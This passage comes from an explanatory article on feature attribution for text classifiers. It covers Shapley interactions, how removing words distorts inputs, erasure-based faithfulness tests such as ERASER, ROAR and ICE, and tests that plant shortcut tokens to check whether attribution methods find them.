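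Choosing a better pair of numbers would not help. Suppose a second model has never learned negation and simply adds 0.75 for "not" and subtracts 0.25 for "bad". Its output on "not bad" is also 0.5, with the same Shapley values of 0.75 and −0.25, but it treats "not" alone as strong praise and "bad" alone as a mild complaint. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell the two models apart.

The missing information is the interaction, the part of the output that the words produce only together:

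v(both) − v("not") − v("bad") + v(neither) = 0.5 − 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.5.

For the second model it is 0. For the two words of praise in min(1, a + b) it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which is negative because each word makes the other redundant.

Trained models differ in this way. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) compared two classifiers on "this movie was not bad", using a version of integrated gradients that scores pairs of words. DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was 98.2% confident that the sentence was positive, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler network was 97.6% confident that it was negative, and most of its interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The pair scores explain why one model is right and the other wrong. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress",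 where single-word methods assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", although neither word is usually positive.

Scoring groups of words takes a lot of computation because there are so many groups. A 500-word review has 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million triples, and according to Kang and colleagues, earlier methods could handle only about 20 features. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter and choosing its deletions to find them. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) cut the number of runs by a further factor of ten, relying on the observation that when a large group of words interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) fits decision trees to the sampled outputs and computes the interactions exactly from the trees. Its estimates had the lowest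 error on 54 datasets, though the step that corrects for the trees' mistakes can make the estimates worse for groups of three or more words. These methods largely solve the computation problem for reviews of ordinary length, but a simple heat map can't display their results, since colouring single words cannot show that two of them belong together.

### What goes in the gap

All of these calculations assume that v(S) is already defined, and the proof that Shapley values are unique doesn't specify how to remove a word. Sarpong and Commey list three ways to define an absent feature: replace it with a fixed reference value, average over values drawn independently of the rest of the input, or average over values that are likely given the rest. The last two agree in general only if the features are independent, so they can differ for words, which depend on one another.

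Most software for text replaces the word with a fixed value, and the model's reaction to that value can be much larger than the effect of the missing word. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. When they replaced the comma after "clearly" with a padding token, the probability fell to 0.890. Leave-one-out would give the comma a score of 0.089, but the classifier was probably reacting to a padding token in the middle of a sentence.

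Their alternative is to use BERT to predict words for the gap and average the classifier's outputs over them, weighted by probability. This cut the average score of words that people had tagged as neutral from 0.175 to 0.053. But natural substitutes can restore the meaning that the deletion was supposed to remove. If "rude" is deleted from "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", the likely substitutes are "slow", "surly" and other complaints, so averaging over them would give "rude" a low score even if the classifier depends heavily on the complaint.

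Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing words from a text. They applied each to the same randomly chosen words, up to 80% of the text, and measured how much accuracy BERT and a similar model lost. The models lost least when a mask token replaced the word, or when the word stayed in place but the model's attention to it was blocked. Zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than the mask token did. Averaging over likely substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, which seems to count against Kim and colleagues' method. But accuracy is a rough measure here, because it also falls when a fluent substitute changes the sentence's meaning, and BERT has little context for proposing substitutes when most of the text is gone.

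Even the best filler leaves a deeper problem, which Hase and colleagues illustrate with a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, so every score is the output on the word minus the output on the mask. The training data contained no lone masks, so the model's output on one depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights, and every score partly depends on them too. Their solution is to include partly deleted texts in the training, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but it doesn't help an auditor, because the retrained model is not the one under audit.

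Deleting more words produces text less like anything in the model's training data. The 128 copies of the lobster review include "lobster but waiter" and "and but rude". They also include "Excellent waiter", which is fluent but compliments the waiter when the diner did not. One term in the Shapley value of "rude" is the difference between the outputs on "Excellent rude waiter" and "Excellent waiter".

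Most of today's generative models were trained to predict the next token, without masks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that such models have no trained "empty" token, and that zero vectors and padding are just unfamiliar inputs. Its own model was trained with masks, so masking is a fair operation there. Other papers remove words in different ways. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the end-of-text token, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tests its scores with padding, and *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention so that the remaining tokens keep their positions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask and holds that this introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts, which can be true only if the model has learned what the mask means.

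### The friendly waiter is never there

Even if a model correctly read every gap as "the diner wrote nothing here", deletion would answer only one kind of question, which is how things would have gone without some factor. Covert and colleagues connect this to what psychologists call subtractive counterfactual reasoning. Deleting "rude" from the lobster review, or the whole phrase "but rude waiter", would show how the model rates a review that doesn't mention the service. The restaurant's owner may well want to know instead what the rating would have been if the waiter had been friendly.

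Sampling more copies can't produce that review because, as Mardaoui and Garreau point out, LIME's copies contain only words from the original text. The same is true of leave-one-out and SHAP. One of the 128 copies happens to read "Excellent lobster and waiter", which praises the service but leaves out the decor, and SHAP combines it with all the others.

Two classifiers can give identical outputs on all 128 copies even if one adds a star for the word "friendly" and the other ignores it. Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP must then give both classifiers the same scores, because none of the copies contains "friendly". Yet replacing the complaint with "friendly" would change their outputs by different amounts. Filling the gap with likely words helps little, since a language model will seldom predict "friendly" in "but ▢ waiter".

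### Why people use them anyway

Deletion has two advantages over gradients. Every score comes from running the actual model on an actual string of tokens, without interpolating between embeddings or approximating the network's layers. Deletion also works when only the model's outputs are available. Kang and colleagues used their method to examine reasoning errors by GPT-4o mini, which no gradient method could have done because OpenAI has not released the model's weights. However, a generative model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and *llmSHAP* (2025) observes that some of the guarantees behind Shapley values can then fail.

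These methods also measure something precise. Once the user has fixed the filler and the output, v(S) is a fact about the model that anyone with access can check. Despite their criticism, Hase and colleagues agree that when a trained model's confidence drops after a replacement, the replacement undoubtedly caused the drop.

This is often enough to find shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. After running the classifier on thousands of posts with words deleted, LIME ranked "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the top words for one prediction. These words come from the message headers. A simple word count then confirmed that the classifier had learned to use the headers, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts and 99% of those were from the atheism group.

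## Can faithfulness be measured by removing words?

If an attribution has found the words that matter to a prediction, removing them should change the prediction, and removing all the other words should not. An erasure test can check this for any attribution method. It removes either the highest-scored words or all the others, then records the new output of the model being explained.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

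DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two erasure tests that much later work builds on. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the words that support each label. Let r be the set of highest-scored words in a text x, and let N give the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = N(x) − N(x without r)

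sufficiency = N(x) − N(r alone).

A faithful attribution should have a high comprehensiveness score, because removing the important words should make the model's original prediction much less probable. It should have a low sufficiency score, despite the name, because keeping only the important words should barely lower that probability.

The lobster review had a probability of 0.59 for four stars. Suppose one attribution ranks "excellent" and "rude" highest while another ranks "and" and "but" highest, and the classifier gives these invented probabilities for the shortened reviews:

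| Top two words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent, rude | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| and, but | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The first attribution does better on both tests. The tests can also disagree, most easily when words are redundant. The toy function min(1, a + b) outputs 1 if either of two words of praise is present. If both are present and an attribution gives all the credit to a, removing a leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst result. Keeping only a also leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 0, the best result.

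Researchers must also choose how many words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues either removed as many words as people had marked on average, or averaged the results of removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens.

Removing random words also tends to lower the probability, so a raw score means little without a comparison. DeYoung and colleagues therefore scored random rankings too. These are their averages for a BERT-based model on e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset:

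| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |
| Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |

The words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than random words did.

### Judging deletion by deletion

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. But LIME computes its scores by deleting words and measuring how the output changes, and comprehensiveness is computed in nearly the same way. If r contains a single word, comprehensiveness equals that word's leave-one-out score, provided both calculations use the same output and remove words in the same way. No other method's top word can then have higher comprehensiveness than leave-one-out's top word.

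Hase and colleagues searched directly for the explanations that score best on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their simplest method tries random sets of words and keeps the one that scores best. Given the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000 per explanation, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. The method they recommend starts from ten random sets, changes them step by step and keeps each improvement. It beat LIME on comprehensiveness by up to 20.8 points out of 100.

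Whether that recommendation is sensible depends on what "faithful" means. If a faithful explanation is the set of words whose removal has the largest effect, one should search for that set directly, and the search's better score is legitimate. But if the test is meant to provide evidence about something else, such as how the model combines its words, a method that optimises the test has an advantage unrelated to that question. An erasure test is therefore poor evidence that deletion methods are more faithful than gradient methods. It is a fairer comparison of two gradient methods, since neither uses the model's outputs on the shortened texts.

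### The out-of-distribution objection

The classifier's training data contained nothing like "lobster and decor, but waiter". If its confidence drops on that string, the missing words or the broken text may be the cause. In 2019, Hooker and others raised this objection for image classifiers, for which the test replaces important pixels with a blank value.

Hase and colleagues think the objection needs restating, because the replacement certainly caused the drop. They object that the size of the drop depends partly on chance factors in training, as it does for scores computed by masking. Readers of a faithfulness score don't expect this. Hase and colleagues call the score "socially misaligned", meaning that people interpret it as something other than what it is.

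To see how much this matters, they trained some BERT models normally and others on a mixture of full and partly deleted texts. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness found by random search was 55.8 points for the normal models and 31.6 for those trained with deletions. The ranking of methods could also change. On SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI, they compared LIME with Anchors, which looks for a small set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. Anchors had better (lower) sufficiency than LIME on the normal models (11.9 against 20.0) but worse on the models trained with deletions (31.0 against 27.1).

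Scores are generally better on normal models than on models trained on fragments. Hase and colleagues argue that this is because fragments confuse a normal model, which makes it easier to find ones that push its confidence towards 0 or 1. Some of the difference may also reflect a real change in the model, because training on fragments may lead it to rely on different words. Either way, a high erasure score on a normal model is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems.

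### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and others proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") as a remedy. The tester removes the highest-scored parts of every input in the dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on inputs with gaps, a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information. If removing the highest-scored parts lowers accuracy no more than removing random parts, the test provides no evidence that the scores are faithful.

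Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and fixed a problem with redundancy. Their example is "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the model relies on "great" and a faithful attribution ranks that word first. Once "great" is masked, a retrained model can learn to use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high and the attribution looks unfaithful. Recursive ROAR masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains, recomputes the scores with the new model and masks another 10%, until all tokens are masked. A faithful method should find "liked" in the second round. On an artificial problem with four interchangeable informative features, the recursive version removed the features in a correct order and ordinary ROAR did not.

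The result is a curve of performance against the share of tokens masked, with a second curve for random masking. Madsen and colleagues summarise the two as

(area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and performance with everything masked).

For instance, if accuracy at some point is 80% with random masking, 65% with the method's masking and 50% with everything masked, the method has lowered accuracy below the random level by 15 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 50%. A negative result means that masking by score lowered accuracy less than masking at random.

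They tested eight datasets with two kinds of model: an LSTM, an older network that reads a text token by token, and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Three of the datasets show how much the results vary:

| Dataset and model | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LSTM | 18.7% | −10.7% | −13.9% |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 50.7% | 41.0% | 56.7% |
| Long film reviews, LSTM | 3.1% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
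| Long film reviews, RoBERTa | 25.4% | 16.9% | 35.1% |
| Artificial stories, LSTM | 73.0% | 53.9% | 25.9% |
| Artificial stories, RoBERTa | 34.0% | 22.4% | −27.9% |

On SNLI, integrated gradients was the worst of the three methods for the LSTM and the best for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues' version needed 50 gradient calculations per text, but even with its axioms, the method was not reliably better than a plain gradient. They conclude that nobody can recommend one method in general, and that people should measure faithfulness for their own task and model.

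Retraining creates a new problem because the masks can reveal the label. Suppose the scores lead the tester to mask "bad" in negative reviews only. Any review that still contains "bad" is then positive, and the retrained model can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. They saw signs of leakage for RoBERTa on the artificial stories, where performance rose slightly at 60% masking, so the −27.9% figure may understate the method's faithfulness. That figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −77% to −10%.

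A more basic limitation is that each round produces a different model. Recursive ROAR therefore measures how well a method tends to work for an architecture on a dataset, while an auditor usually wants to know about the one model a company has deployed. The test also requires scores for every text in every round. According to Madsen and colleagues, this rules out computationally demanding methods such as SHAP and makes large language models difficult to test.

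### Models that know what a mask means

Another option is to train the model on masked texts once, before explaining its predictions. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did this during fine-tuning, when a pretrained model learns a particular task. They left half of the texts in each batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens in the other half, anywhere from none to all. Researchers can then test faithfulness on the same model that people use for predictions.

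Fine-tuning with masks did not lower RoBERTa's average performance on intact texts across 16 datasets. Its benefit is easiest to see when every word is masked. The model then receives only the length of the text, and it should do at least as well as always picking the most common label. Models fine-tuned with masks did at least that well, but normally fine-tuned models did worse, which is hard to explain except as a reaction to strange input. A statistical test of the models' internal states also found masked texts consistently unusual only for the normally fine-tuned models, apart from a few datasets at 100% masking.

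Madsen and colleagues ran the recursive test without retraining on nine attribution methods and variants. On short film-review sentences, the plain gradient reached 40%, integrated gradients 106% and leave-one-out 171%. Results above 100% are possible because these versions of integrated gradients and leave-one-out keep the sign of each score. When the words that support the correct label are masked first, the words that oppose it remain, and the model can do worse than if it saw no words. The versions that ignore signs reached 45% for integrated gradients and 55% for leave-one-out.

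Masked training makes the deletions fair, but the test is still circular because it favours attribution methods that also delete words. The best result, 187%, came from a search for the masking order that does the most damage. On one set of artificial stories, however, integrated gradients matched leave-one-out at 136%, close to the search's 139%, so gradient methods can do as well as deletion methods even on this test.

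The procedure suits masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which were pretrained with the mask token, but most current language models were not. Madsen and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to tell an instruction-following model that part of the text is redacted, but they leave such models to future work.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines fine-tuning with smaller removals. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with up to a fraction β of the elements randomly removed. The test then removes a random part of the highest-scored elements, up to the same limit. If β is 0.1 and an attribution selects 20 words from a 100-word review, the test removes at most 10 of the 20 at a time and averages the results over different random choices. The copy has therefore been trained on removals of this size. Because the training removals are random, one copy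 works for all attribution methods, and the positions of the removed words cannot reveal the label during training, as they can in ROAR. But the copy may still respond differently from the original model.

A milder approach keeps the original model and avoids removing whole words. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a software package for comparing attribution methods, uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These blank out random parts of each token's embedding, in proportions that depend on the token's score. Dhaini and colleagues cite evidence that the soft versions are more accurate, but a partly blanked embedding, like the points on an integrated-gradients path, doesn't represent an actual word.

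### Testing the tests

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, observe that faithfulness tests can disagree and propose a measure called diagnosticity to judge which ones work. A test's diagnosticity is the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. A test that ranks explanations at random has a diagnosticity of 0.5.

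It is hard to find pairs of explanations for which the right answer is known. Chan, Kong and Liang used random scores as the unfaithful explanations. Zheng and colleagues started with a good attribution method and added increasing amounts of noise to its output, so the correct ranking runs from the least noise to the most. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did. Plain removal sometimes rated completely random attributions above ones that matched the known answer. This is useful evidence against plain removal, but noise is easy to detect, and a real attribution method can be wrong systematically, for instance by always favouring rare words.

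Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built harder pairs by editing the facts stored in a model. In one version, the capital of France is Berlin; in another, it is London. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but "because Berlin is" is a faithful explanation only for the first. They compared seven tests on four tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Only one test had a diagnosticity above 0.5, the score expected from guessing, on every task with both models. It rewords a model's written reasoning and measures how much the answer changes. Its advantage over guessing was statistically significant in five of the eight combinations of task and model. Another test, which replaces the reasoning with dots and measures the same change, had a diagnosticity of 0.82 for Qwen on fact-checking but 0.28 for Gemma on the same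 task.

These seven tests judge explanations written in sentences, so the results don't apply directly to comprehensiveness or Recursive ROAR. Some of the low scores also come from how the tests were evaluated. A tie counts as a failure, which is probably why tests with only yes-or-no results scored close to 0, and the edits often seem not to have worked in one of the four tasks. Still, replacing reasoning with dots is an erasure test, and its failure on Gemma shows that a reasonable-sounding test can favour the wrong explanation.

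### Comparison with random words

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and tests whether the highest-scored words preserve its prediction better than the same number of random words under the same treatment. Random words serve as the baseline because, if broken text lowers the model's confidence no matter which words are missing, it should affect random selections too.

They first measure how much of the prediction the selected words retain:

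retention = (s(r) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅)).

Here s(x) is the model's score for its prediction on the full text, s(r) is the score when only the selected words remain, and s(∅) is the score on an empty input. In the paper's example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. The score is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with no text. The two words therefore retain (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) ≈ 79% of the prediction. The test repeats this for 50 random selections of the same size. If the chosen words retain more of the prediction than 46 of the random selections do, the win rate is 92%.

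Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, LFM2, Llama-3.2, Llama-3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. All are small and old by the standards of late 2026. For each model, they selected the top 20% of tokens twice, once by attention averaged over the whole network and once by gradient. They used 500 texts from each of four English datasets: short film-review sentences (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), e-SNLI and news topics (AG News).

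They also removed the other words in two ways. Deletion leaves only the selected words. Replacement fills the gaps with stretches of other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that indicate the label. The choice can decide the verdict, as some of the win rates for Llama-3.2 show:

| Dataset and attribution | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| e-SNLI, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
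| Long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Short film-review sentences, attention | 53.2% | 52.7% |

In the top row, deletion makes attention look highly faithful, while replacement makes it look worse than random. Neither treatment is neutral, because deletion presents the selected words in isolation and replacement surrounds them with words that have their own meanings. If "slow" and "familiar" fill the gaps around "gorgeous" and "seductive", the selected words must outweigh evidence that wasn't in the review.

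However, the 44-point reversal is an outlier. The median gap for attention was 1.7 points across the 21 combinations of model and dataset with short texts. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and trusting a verdict more when the two agree. They support this with four sentences in which the gradient picked out an uninformative word such as "a" and both treatments gave a win rate of 0%, along with a few clear successes. These examples are hand-picked, so they illustrate the rule but provide little evidence that it works.

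### Is a third of attributions worse than random?

The headline result of *ICE* is that nearly a third of the English results are "anti-faithful", meaning that the selected words do worse than random ones. The count is correct. Seven models, four datasets and two attribution methods make 56 combinations under deletion, and 18 have a win rate below 50%:

| Win rate under deletion | Attention | Gradient | Total |
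|---|---|---|---|
| 45% to 50% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 40% to 45% | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Below 40% | 0 | 2 | 2 |

50% is a lenient threshold for calling an attribution "anti-faithful". If all 56 attributions had been random, about 28 would have fallen below it, or slightly more because the test counts ties as losses. The paper's own figure sets the threshold at 40%, and only the gradient attributions for GPT-2 on e-SNLI (29.5%) and DeepSeek on news topics (39.1%) fall below that.

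Basu and Chakraborty publish confidence intervals for only five results, the widest about 5.5 points either way. With that margin, the nine combinations between 45% and 50% are indistinguishable from random. That leaves nine of 56 combinations that are probably worse than random.

Even the lowest of these needs careful interpretation. When Basu and Chakraborty tried three wordings of the e-SNLI prompt, GPT-2 was right 31 to 34% of the time, about chance for three labels. Its gradient win rate ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% depending on the wording. An explanation can be faithful to a model that is guessing, but a win rate that varies this much with the prompt is not a stable measure of how faithful gradient explanations are.

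Some attributions are worse than random. On French film reviews, attention in GPT-2 had a win rate of 15.8% with deletion and 23.9% with replacement. DeYoung and colleagues reported random rankings for every dataset in ERASER, so Basu and Chakraborty are mistaken when they say that it had no random baseline and that nobody could therefore detect such cases. *ICE* adds a comparison for each text and an estimate of the uncertainty.

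*ICE* also compares faithfulness with plausibility. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral on e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the selected words overlapped with the words people marked, and correlated this overlap with the win rate. All six correlations, for attention and gradient in each model, were between −0.02 and 0.04. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's view that agreement with human judgments is not a test of faithfulness, though the result comes from one dataset, and one of the three models performed at chance.

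### What a good result establishes

If deleting a set of words changes the model's output more than deleting random words, and the same holds for replacing them, the output depends on those words more than on most others in the text. This dependence is causal, and identifying it is enough for a developer who wants to know where to look for a shortcut.

Removing words often can't establish whether a single heat map is faithful. On BERT, Basu and Chakraborty also counted the texts for which the selected words beat random ones by a statistically significant margin. For short film-review sentences, LIME's selections did so on 11.4% of texts, while those from attention, gradients and integrated gradients did so on none. For long reviews, the figure was 57.4% for the gradient and zero for LIME, so a method that works by deletion does not always do best on a deletion test. A good average over 500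 texts does not show that the explanation of one applicant's rejection or one defendant's risk score is faithful.

The standard erasure tests also use only the order of the scores. Suppose one attribution gives "rude" a score of −0.5 and "excellent" 0.4, and another gives them −0.05 and 0.04. The tests remove the same words in the same order for both, so the results are identical, even though the first attribution assigns each word ten times the contribution. The results don't show how the words worked together either. If removing "but rude" changes the prediction, the classifier may have used the meaning of the complaint, or it may take a star off for any "but".

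Like the deletion methods, erasure tests can't show how the model would respond to a word that was never in the text, such as "friendly" in the lobster review.

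## Do the methods find words that a model is known to use?

Erasure tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows which words an ordinary classifier relies on. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a classifier on text with a planted word that gives away the label, confirming that the classifier uses the word, and checking whether an attribution method ranks it first. Sarpong and Commey consider this approach especially useful for text because many real shortcuts are particular words or stock phrases, which are easy to insert and verify.

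### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues turned the idea into a step-by-step protocol. They used three datasets with two labels each: short film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, long film reviews about ten times that length, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not toxic. From each dataset they copied random texts, inserted made-up tokens such as "#0" and "#1", and set the labels according to those tokens. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, #1 but rude waiter" would get label 1 regardless of its sentiment. They added these texts to the original data, which made each dataset 20% larger, then trained one classifier on the mixture and another of the same type on the original data alone.

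They planted three kinds of shortcut. In the single-token shortcut, "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1. In the token-in-context shortcut, "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also present. In the ordered-pair shortcut, the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and the label depends on which comes first. For the two-token shortcuts, they also added single special tokens to some of the original texts without changing the labels, so the model could not succeed by spotting one token.

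Next, they checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts, using test sets in which every text contained one. The BERT classifiers trained on the mixtures were right at least 99.7% of the time on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and those based on an LSTM, the older type of network, at least 99.8%. The classifiers trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, so nothing they had learned from that data predicted the labels in these test sets. On ordinary texts, training on the mixtures lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

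Finally, Bastings and colleagues score the attribution methods with two measures. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that are planted, where k is the number of planted tokens, one or two. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a method ranks one planted token 1st and the other 40th, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 40. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a rank of 2.

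### A simple method wins on BERT

These are the precision scores on long film reviews, where a random ranking scores about 0.01 or less:

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
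| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The special token is BERT's mask token or the LSTM's token for unknown words.

The gradient's norm was the best method on BERT by a wide margin, with a precision of at least 0.99 on seven of the nine combinations, although some researchers had dismissed it as unsuitable because it is never negative. On the LSTM, it usually found only one of the two planted tokens. Gradient times input did better on the LSTM, where it found every single-token shortcut, than on BERT, where it found only 29 to 59% of them. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections let information bypass each layer, but they did not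 test this.

When gradient times input misses the planted token on BERT, it seems to score the token as strong evidence against the label it determined, rather than merely overlooking it. On long reviews with a single planted token, the method's precision was 0.59 and the token's mean rank was 106. These figures imply that the token's average rank in the reviews where it was missed was about 257, which is near the bottom of a typical review. The lowest ranks go to tokens with large negative scores, which count as evidence against the label.

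A method that did well on an easy shortcut could do poorly on a harder one. On the LSTM, the precision of gradient times input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the label depended on a token in context. Precision also depended on a method's settings. For the ordered pair on long reviews, LIME's precision on BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 altered copies to 0.70 with 1,000, and barely changed after that. For the token in context on short sentences, its precision was 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 with deletion. Bastings and colleagues think this is because BERT saw the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token. For integrated gradients with a mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit reduced precision from 0.69 to 0.27 on toxic comments with a single planted token.

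Poor settings can make an attribution method miss a shortcut. Bastings and colleagues describe an experiment by Pezeshkpour and others in which attribution found single planted tokens in short film-review sentences only 12 to 13% of the time. They blame how that team averaged the gradient's entries. A developer using the same settings could easily have concluded that the classifier used no shortcut.

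All these results come from a single run with one trained model per combination, so differences of a few points mean little. But the difference between 0.99 and 0.41 for two ways of summarising the same gradient is too large, and too consistent across datasets, to be due to chance.

### Real shortcuts are harder

"#0" appears nowhere in ordinary text, and the rule is always right where it applies. Real shortcuts are less clear-cut. For example, Bastings and colleagues cite BERT film-review classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The token "3" means nothing by itself and has many other uses. A method that finds "#0" may therefore still miss ratings, though one that misses "#0" will probably do poorly on ratings too.

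*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) provides some evidence on weaker shortcuts. It planted words in Yelp reviews and computed SHAP scores for BERT on 100 test reviews. The planted words had large positive scores for the label they accompanied in training, and the scores shrank as the correlation between word and label weakened. The same happened when the shortcut was a set of synonyms.

A highlight also can't express an abstract rule. Even a method that handles the ordered pair perfectly highlights "#0" and "#1" in every text, whichever comes first, so the reader learns that these tokens matter but not that their order does. For a rule such as "the second sentence follows if it repeats the words of the first", the highlights would cover every repeated word. Bastings and colleagues restricted their tests to particular tokens partly for this reason. They doubt that a person could recover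 even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen heat maps.

### Articles in beer reviews

Planting a feature does not force a model to use it, because the rest of the text may predict the label equally well. Bastings and colleagues check whether the model uses the feature after training. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, address the problem before training by making the original text a poor predictor of the label. When there are two labels, they keep each text's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A classifier that ignores the planted feature then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). If r is 0.5, this limit is 50%, so nearly all of the success of a classifier with 97% accuracy must come from the planted feature.

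One experiment used 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. Every "a", "an" and "the" was changed to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer learned to predict the labels from these articles and was right more than 97% of the time. Since only the articles predicted the labels, they should have received nearly all the attention. They made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, or 10.3% on average over 11 training runs.

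In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review depended on the label, and those in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, compared with about 12.6% for the uninformative articles in the first half. When the informative articles came first, one trained model attended to them almost exclusively. Ten further training runs did not consistently reproduce this pattern, which would have made attention look faithful if only the first model had been examined.

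The network's design probably explains much of this. The LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words into each position before the model applies attention, so the model can get information about "the" by attending to "beer". The attention weight on a position therefore doesn't measure only how much the model uses the word there.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which one component selects some of the words and another predicts the label from those words alone. In the simple version, the models selected articles almost perfectly, except for one that favoured the opening words of each review. In the harder version, the models again selected almost only articles, but one type often picked uninformative articles and missed informative ones. Rationale models guarantee that the prediction depends only on the selected words, but some of those words may not influence it.

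The text experiments did not include gradients, LIME or SHAP. Zhou and colleagues tested these on bird photographs with planted artefacts, and none reliably put all of its attribution on the altered area. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% there when the area covered 40% of the image. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. The same difficulty arises with text, since a heat map has no word to colour if a classifier predicts "negative" because a word is missing.

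They recommend that developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it before they explain the real model. The reversal between the LSTM and BERT suggests that the practice model should have the same architecture as the real one.

### Data with nothing to find

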